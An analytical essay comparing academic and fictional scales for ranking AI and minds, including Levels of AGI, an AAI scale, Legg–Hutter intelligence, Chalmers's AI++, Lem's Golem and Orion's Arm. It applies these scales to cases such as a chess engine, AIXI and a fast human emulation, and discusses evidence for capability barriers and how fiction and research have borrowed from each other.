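Lem and Orion's Arm rank minds by the barriers they have crossed, although no known limit on self-improvement implies that such barriers exist. Most researchers' scales rank systems by how well they perform. The six main scales also differ in where they start, where they end and who could use them:

| Scale | What it ranks | Type of scale | Zero point | Rule for promotion | Top | Who can apply it | Role of self-improvement |
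|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Performance of AI systems, narrow or general | Ordinal | Software without AI | Reach a higher percentile of skilled adults on most tasks | Better than all humans | Anyone with a standard set of tasks, which doesn't exist yet | None |
| AAI scale | What agents can do alone, and how they improve | Ordinal levels, plus an index from 0 to 1 | Fixed scripts | Pass every gate for the level | Better than groups of experts | An examiner with Chojecki's tests, which exist only in outline | Required from AAI-2 upwards |
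| Legg–Hutter score | Reward over all computable tasks | Ratio scale of reward, for a fixed reference machine | No reward anywhere | No levels | AIXI | Nobody exactly, though sampling gives estimates | None |
| Chalmers's AI to AI++ | General intelligence | Ordinal up to AI+, but AI++ needs measurable distances | None given; "AI" starts at the average human | Pass the cleverest human, then lead by the gap between human and mouse | No upper limit | Anyone with a single measure of intelligence, if there is one | Leads from AI+ to AI++ |
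| Lem's ladder | Kinds of mind | Ordinal, with branches | The human brain | Cross a zone of silence | Perhaps a limit from physics | Only minds that have already crossed | A risky rebuilding at each zone |
| Orion's Arm's S levels | Kinds of mind | Ordinal, with possible branches | Humans and similar AI systems | Build a successor beyond a barrier | S6, as far as anyone knows | Higher minds | Rapid between barriers, no help at them |

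### Five cases on six scales

The company in the next table is a group of 20,000 well-coordinated experts, about as many as Genewein and colleagues expect a superintelligence to beat. The emulation is a computer copy of an average adult's brain that runs a thousand times as fast as the original.

| Case | Levels of AGI | AAI scale | Legg–Hutter score | Chalmers | Lem | Orion's Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
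| Chess engine | Level 5, narrow | AAI-0 at most | Low | Below AI | Below zero, if it counts as a mind | Below S0 |
| Leading general model of late 2026 | Level 1 or above, general | AAI-1 or AAI-2 | Unknown | Depends on the measure | Unknown | S0 or below |
| Company of 20,000 experts | Level 0 | None, because it is the rival to beat | Probably above one expert | Comparable to AI+, but not a machine | Zero | S0 |
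| Fast human emulation | Level 1 at first | Perhaps AAI-2 | Same as the original person | AI | Zero | S0 |
| AIXI | Level 5, general, after enough experience | AAI-1, with an index of 0 | Highest possible | AI++, if the measure leaves room for it | None | Unclear |

### A chess engine and a general model

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* reproduces the Levels of AGI grid, which lists the chess program Stockfish as "Superhuman Narrow AI" because no human can beat it. Stockfish does badly on the AAI scale. Chojecki's index is zero if any of its components is zero, and a chess program neither uses tools nor revises itself. AAI-0 and AAI-1 both specify zero self-revision, so every system at those levels has an index of zero. The index therefore can't distinguish a script that fills in forms from a highly capable agent that never changes itself.

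In Orion's Arm, an S0 mind has to adapt to many kinds of problem, which rules out Stockfish.

A leading general model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, is harder to place because Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it reaches on "most" cognitive tasks. Suppose a model beats 99 per cent of skilled adults on 45 tasks out of 100, beats 60 per cent of them on another 15, and does worse than the typical skilled adult on the other 40. The model is at Level 2 if "most" means more than half, but at Level 1 if it means four fifths.

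Genewein and colleagues thought the models of 2026 were not general enough for Level 2, but the tests that could settle this don't exist. Burnell and colleagues say existing tests don't cover the full range of human abilities and lack robust comparisons with people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that choosing the tests and certifying the results are still tied to Google DeepMind, which wrote the levels. Google DeepMind also makes some of the models.

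On the AAI scale, a model's level depends on whether it can improve itself. Chojecki measures this by taking the model's gain and subtracting any gain an unchanged copy makes over the same period. In one of his examples, an agent and its copy both start at 0.78. The agent adds a new search index and rises to 0.84, while the unchanged copy rises to 0.80, so only 0.04 of the agent's gain counts. A model that can't alter its own network could still pass by improving its tools and notes, but nobody has run the test.

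Chalmers's levels require a single overall measure of intelligence. The model might rank at AI+ on a measure that gave enough weight to mathematics, but below AI on one that emphasised learning from months of experience.

In Orion's Arm, S0 minds are partly aware of themselves, and information means something to them. Humans in the setting check for this with the Turing test, which is sometimes wrong. Transapients have a reliable test, but nobody below S1 can understand their explanation of it. People in 2026 also lack a reliable test.

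### A company and a fast mind

Levels of AGI puts the company at Level 0, alongside people hired online to do small tasks, because it isn't an AI. Its performance might be good enough for Level 5, though, because it could give each task to its best specialist.

The company is S0 on the Orion's Arm scale, even though it has more than 15,600 people and an average S1 mind is, according to *Toposophic Mindmaps*, about 15,600 times as capable as a human-level one. An S1 mind can either spread its attention over 15,000 human-equivalent bodies or focus all of it on a single subject. The experts can only do something like the first, since they can divide a problem among themselves but can't combine into one mind that understands all of it.

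Levels of AGI compares systems with skilled adults, so the fast emulation of an average adult starts at only Level 1. Like the average adult, it lacks most skills, such as reading a balance sheet or translating Finnish. However, it could complete a three-year training course in about 26 hours, and a hundred such courses in less than four months if a human memory could hold them all.

A sped-up emulation of a person gets the same Legg–Hutter score as the original person, because the score depends on which actions an agent chooses and not on how long it takes to choose them. The AAI scale rewards speed mainly through work done per dollar, which doesn't improve if running the emulation a thousand times as fast costs a thousand times as much.

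### The best possible agent

AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score but an AAI index of zero. It updates its beliefs but never revises its own design, and no finite amount of computing power can run it, so its work per dollar is also zero.

AIXI might not reach AI++, which Chalmers defined as at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. Suppose a mouse has a Legg–Hutter score of 0.2, the cleverest human 0.7 and AIXI 0.9. If distance is measured as a difference in scores, AI++ would start at 1.2, which is above the scale's maximum. If the human's score were only 0.4, AI++ would start at 0.6 and AIXI would qualify. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

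Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI also can't model itself as part of its environment, because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable. In Orion's Arm, gaining this ability was a critical boundary that intelligence crossed on its way to S0. By that standard, AIXI, the best possible agent on an academic scale, might fall below the human level on a fictional one. Researchers have since extended the theory to agents that are part of their world, so this limitation may apply only to the original AIXI.

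### Performance or kind of thought

Morris and colleagues chose to rank systems by what they can do rather than how they do it. They argued that scientists have no agreed way to test a machine for consciousness, and that modern language models succeed without learning the way humans do.

Ranking by performance makes a scale easier to test, but it usually needs a human standard, and the scale stops distinguishing between systems soon after they pass that standard. Percentiles have this limit, and so do Chojecki's ability scores, which run from a baseline, such as a well-tuned language model, to a target, such as a team of experts. Any system at or above the target scores 1, so if the target is an expert team's work per dollar, an agent that matches the team gets the same score as one that does a hundred times as much per dollar. The Legg–Hutter score and AI++ extend further, but they don't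 describe how minds at those levels would think.

The fictional scales begin at the human level and rank minds by how they think, which novelists can do because they decide what goes on inside their characters. Researchers have to discover how a real system thinks. Morris and colleagues suggest that progress in understanding how neural networks work internally may eventually let researchers measure this as well as what a system can do. Researchers might then find that a system reasons in a way that no person or earlier model does, but they would still need an argument to establish whether that way of reasoning was higher.

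Whole-number levels also work better if minds tend to stop at them. In Orion's Arm, a mind that has crossed a barrier quickly grows to the limit of its new design and stays there, so most minds are near a barrier. Genewein and colleagues instead assume a continuum, on which a system could be at any point.

### What would count as evidence of a plateau?

Academic models of AI progress usually let the returns to more computing power or research rise and fall gradually. They also leave room for redesign. Genewein and colleagues think the present approach to AI may reach a ceiling, and that researchers would probably respond by looking for new architectures. Lem and Orion's Arm make the stronger claim that at certain points *only* a redesign helps. The two views predict different results:

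| Test | Diminishing returns | A barrier between kinds of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Give the system ten times the computing power | It improves a little | Its thinking doesn't improve |
| Add memory, data or time instead | Some of these help | None of these helps |
| Redesign it on the same hardware | It may improve by any amount | It solves new kinds of problem |
| Show the old design the new one's answers | It can follow them, perhaps slowly | It can't see the point of some of them |

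A slowdown can look like a barrier. Suppose a program solves puzzles by trying every combination of a set of switches. Each extra switch doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more. On a graph, the program would seem to have stopped improving, while a cleverer method might handle thousands of switches. But the old program could always handle one more switch with twice the computing power, so it hasn't reached a barrier in Lem's sense.

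Sudden jumps in ability are also weak evidence of a threshold. Genewein and colleagues cite research suggesting that some apparent jumps come from how people measure ability. Suppose a task has ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time completes about 3 per cent of such tasks. At 90 per cent per step it completes 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent per step it completes 90 per cent. The model has improved steadily on individual steps, but someone who looked only at finished tasks might think it had crossed a threshold.

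A temporary loss of ability just before a jump would be harder to explain this way. Golem describes paralysis in each zone of silence, and one of the invented graphs in Orion's Arm shows a mind's ability crashing shortly before it ascends. But a company that trains a new model from scratch would never see such a crash, because the old model keeps working in the meantime.

The best evidence for a barrier would be many unrelated designs stalling at the same point on tests that still had harder questions left. In Orion's Arm, the first barrier stopped early AI systems whatever their design, and later stopped enhanced humans too. If real systems stalled this way, researchers would still have to rule out a shared cause, such as training data that all came from people. So far, performance has often improved predictably as models grew, which is evidence against a barrier in the range that models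 have already covered, but there could still be one further up.

### Borrowing between fiction and research

Some of the people who shaped the fictional scales also wrote about real AI. Vinge presented his essay on superhuman intelligence at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, the year after *A Fire Upon the Deep* came out. Some people first met his ideas through the novels. *Re: Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1998) quotes the programmer Hal Finney, who learned of Vinge's singularity from *Marooned in Realtime* and recalled that it seemed to involve technology joining people into a group mind, not advanced AI.

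In November 1996, Yudkowsky announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity", which tried to convey how incomprehensible minds smarter than humans would be. He quoted its definition of smartness two weeks later in a reply to a critic, *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996). The definition has four parts:

- What a mind finds obvious, as most adults find 2 + 2.
- What it finds obvious in retrospect, like the answer to a good riddle.
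- What it can comprehend, perhaps after long study, like a difficult proof.
- What it can invent.

Yudkowsky compared the gap between "obvious" and "obvious in retrospect" to the gap between problems a computer can solve quickly and problems whose answers it can check quickly. He also imagined a step up, the "Perceptual Transcend", after which everything a mind could previously understand becomes obvious in retrospect and everything it could previously invent becomes obvious. A mind one step above ours would take in all human knowledge at once, as people take in a picture. He admitted that he came up with the idea in about thirty seconds.

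Orion's Arm gives its ordering rule the full name "Herimann-Glauer-Yudkowski relation of inclusive retrospective obviousness", which alludes to Yudkowsky's definition. But Yudkowsky thought enough computing power could probably produce a Perceptual Transcend by making existing kinds of thought automatic, whereas in Orion's Arm more computing power alone never takes a mind across a barrier.

Yudkowsky expected one such obstacle. In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, he replied to the philosopher Max More that a self-improving AI would probably get stuck when it tried to redesign its own architecture. Once it broke through, he wrote, "it will go all the way". Lem and Orion's Arm instead put another barrier after each one.

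Anders Sandberg, who studied the limits of very fast minds, also helped to write Orion's Arm. Its *Archailects* credits him with writing an entry on beings made of smaller beings and co-writing the history of the AI gods. In Orion's Arm, the real AI researcher Hugo de Garis foresaw the S scale, but this is weaker evidence of borrowing because it is part of the fiction.

The academic scales seem to have taken less from fiction. Morris and colleagues cite the levels of automation for self-driving cars as a precedent, and Chojecki borrows numbered types from Kardashev. Genewein and colleagues mention the Borg, the collective mind in *Star Trek*, only to illustrate one form a society of AI systems might take.

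Because of this borrowing, agreement between the sources is weaker evidence than it looks. Orion's Arm and Yudkowsky both rank minds by what each mind finds obvious, but they did not arrive at this idea independently.

### One ladder or many branches?

Numbered levels such as S0 to S6 can make minds seem to develop in a single direction, with humans near the bottom and gods at the top. Some people in Orion's Arm call this arrangement a Great Chain of Being, after the old religious idea that everything has a place in one order. Readers who accept this picture may assume that an AI far better than people at mathematics must also be wiser, or that every AI has to pass through a humanlike stage as it advances.

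*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) challenges that picture by describing human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities that evolved under particular pressures. It argues that the most capable AI systems need not have the same abilities, and proposes judging systems by how quickly and efficiently they learn important new tasks with realistic resources. The fast emulation would do well by that standard if it could run on such resources, while AIXI would fail because it needs unlimited ones.

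Defenders of the fictional scales can reply that these scales include branches and dead ends. Golem XIII took a different route than Golem XIV did and broke down, and the experts in Orion's Arm don't know whether separate routes past a barrier lead to equivalent minds. *Toposophic Mindmaps* also describes a diagram that shows S0, S1 and S2 minds as overlapping regions, each with a part outside the other two.

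That diagram is a good answer to the objection, but it may undermine the levels. If the regions stand for the ideas that each type of mind can grasp, humans would understand some things that no S1 mind could. And if one mind ranks above another only when it understands everything the other understands, S1 minds wouldn't rank above humans.

A scale with branches still implies a single direction, since a dead end is a failure to go higher. Readers will probably remember the numbers from S0 to S6 better than an unsolved problem about whether routes converge.

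The objection applies at least as strongly to some academic scales. Levels of AGI separates performance from generality, but the Legg–Hutter score gives each agent a single number, and Chojecki combines up to ten scores into one index. He also proposes a penalty for uneven abilities, which by default multiplies the index by the square root of the ratio of the lowest score to the median. If an agent's median score is 0.8 and its lowest is 0.2, the penalty halves its index. This is reasonable for an agent that has to run a whole project alone, because one serious weakness can ruin the work. But when the index is used to rank minds, the penalty makes a mind with strange strengths and weaknesses count as a worse version of a balanced one.
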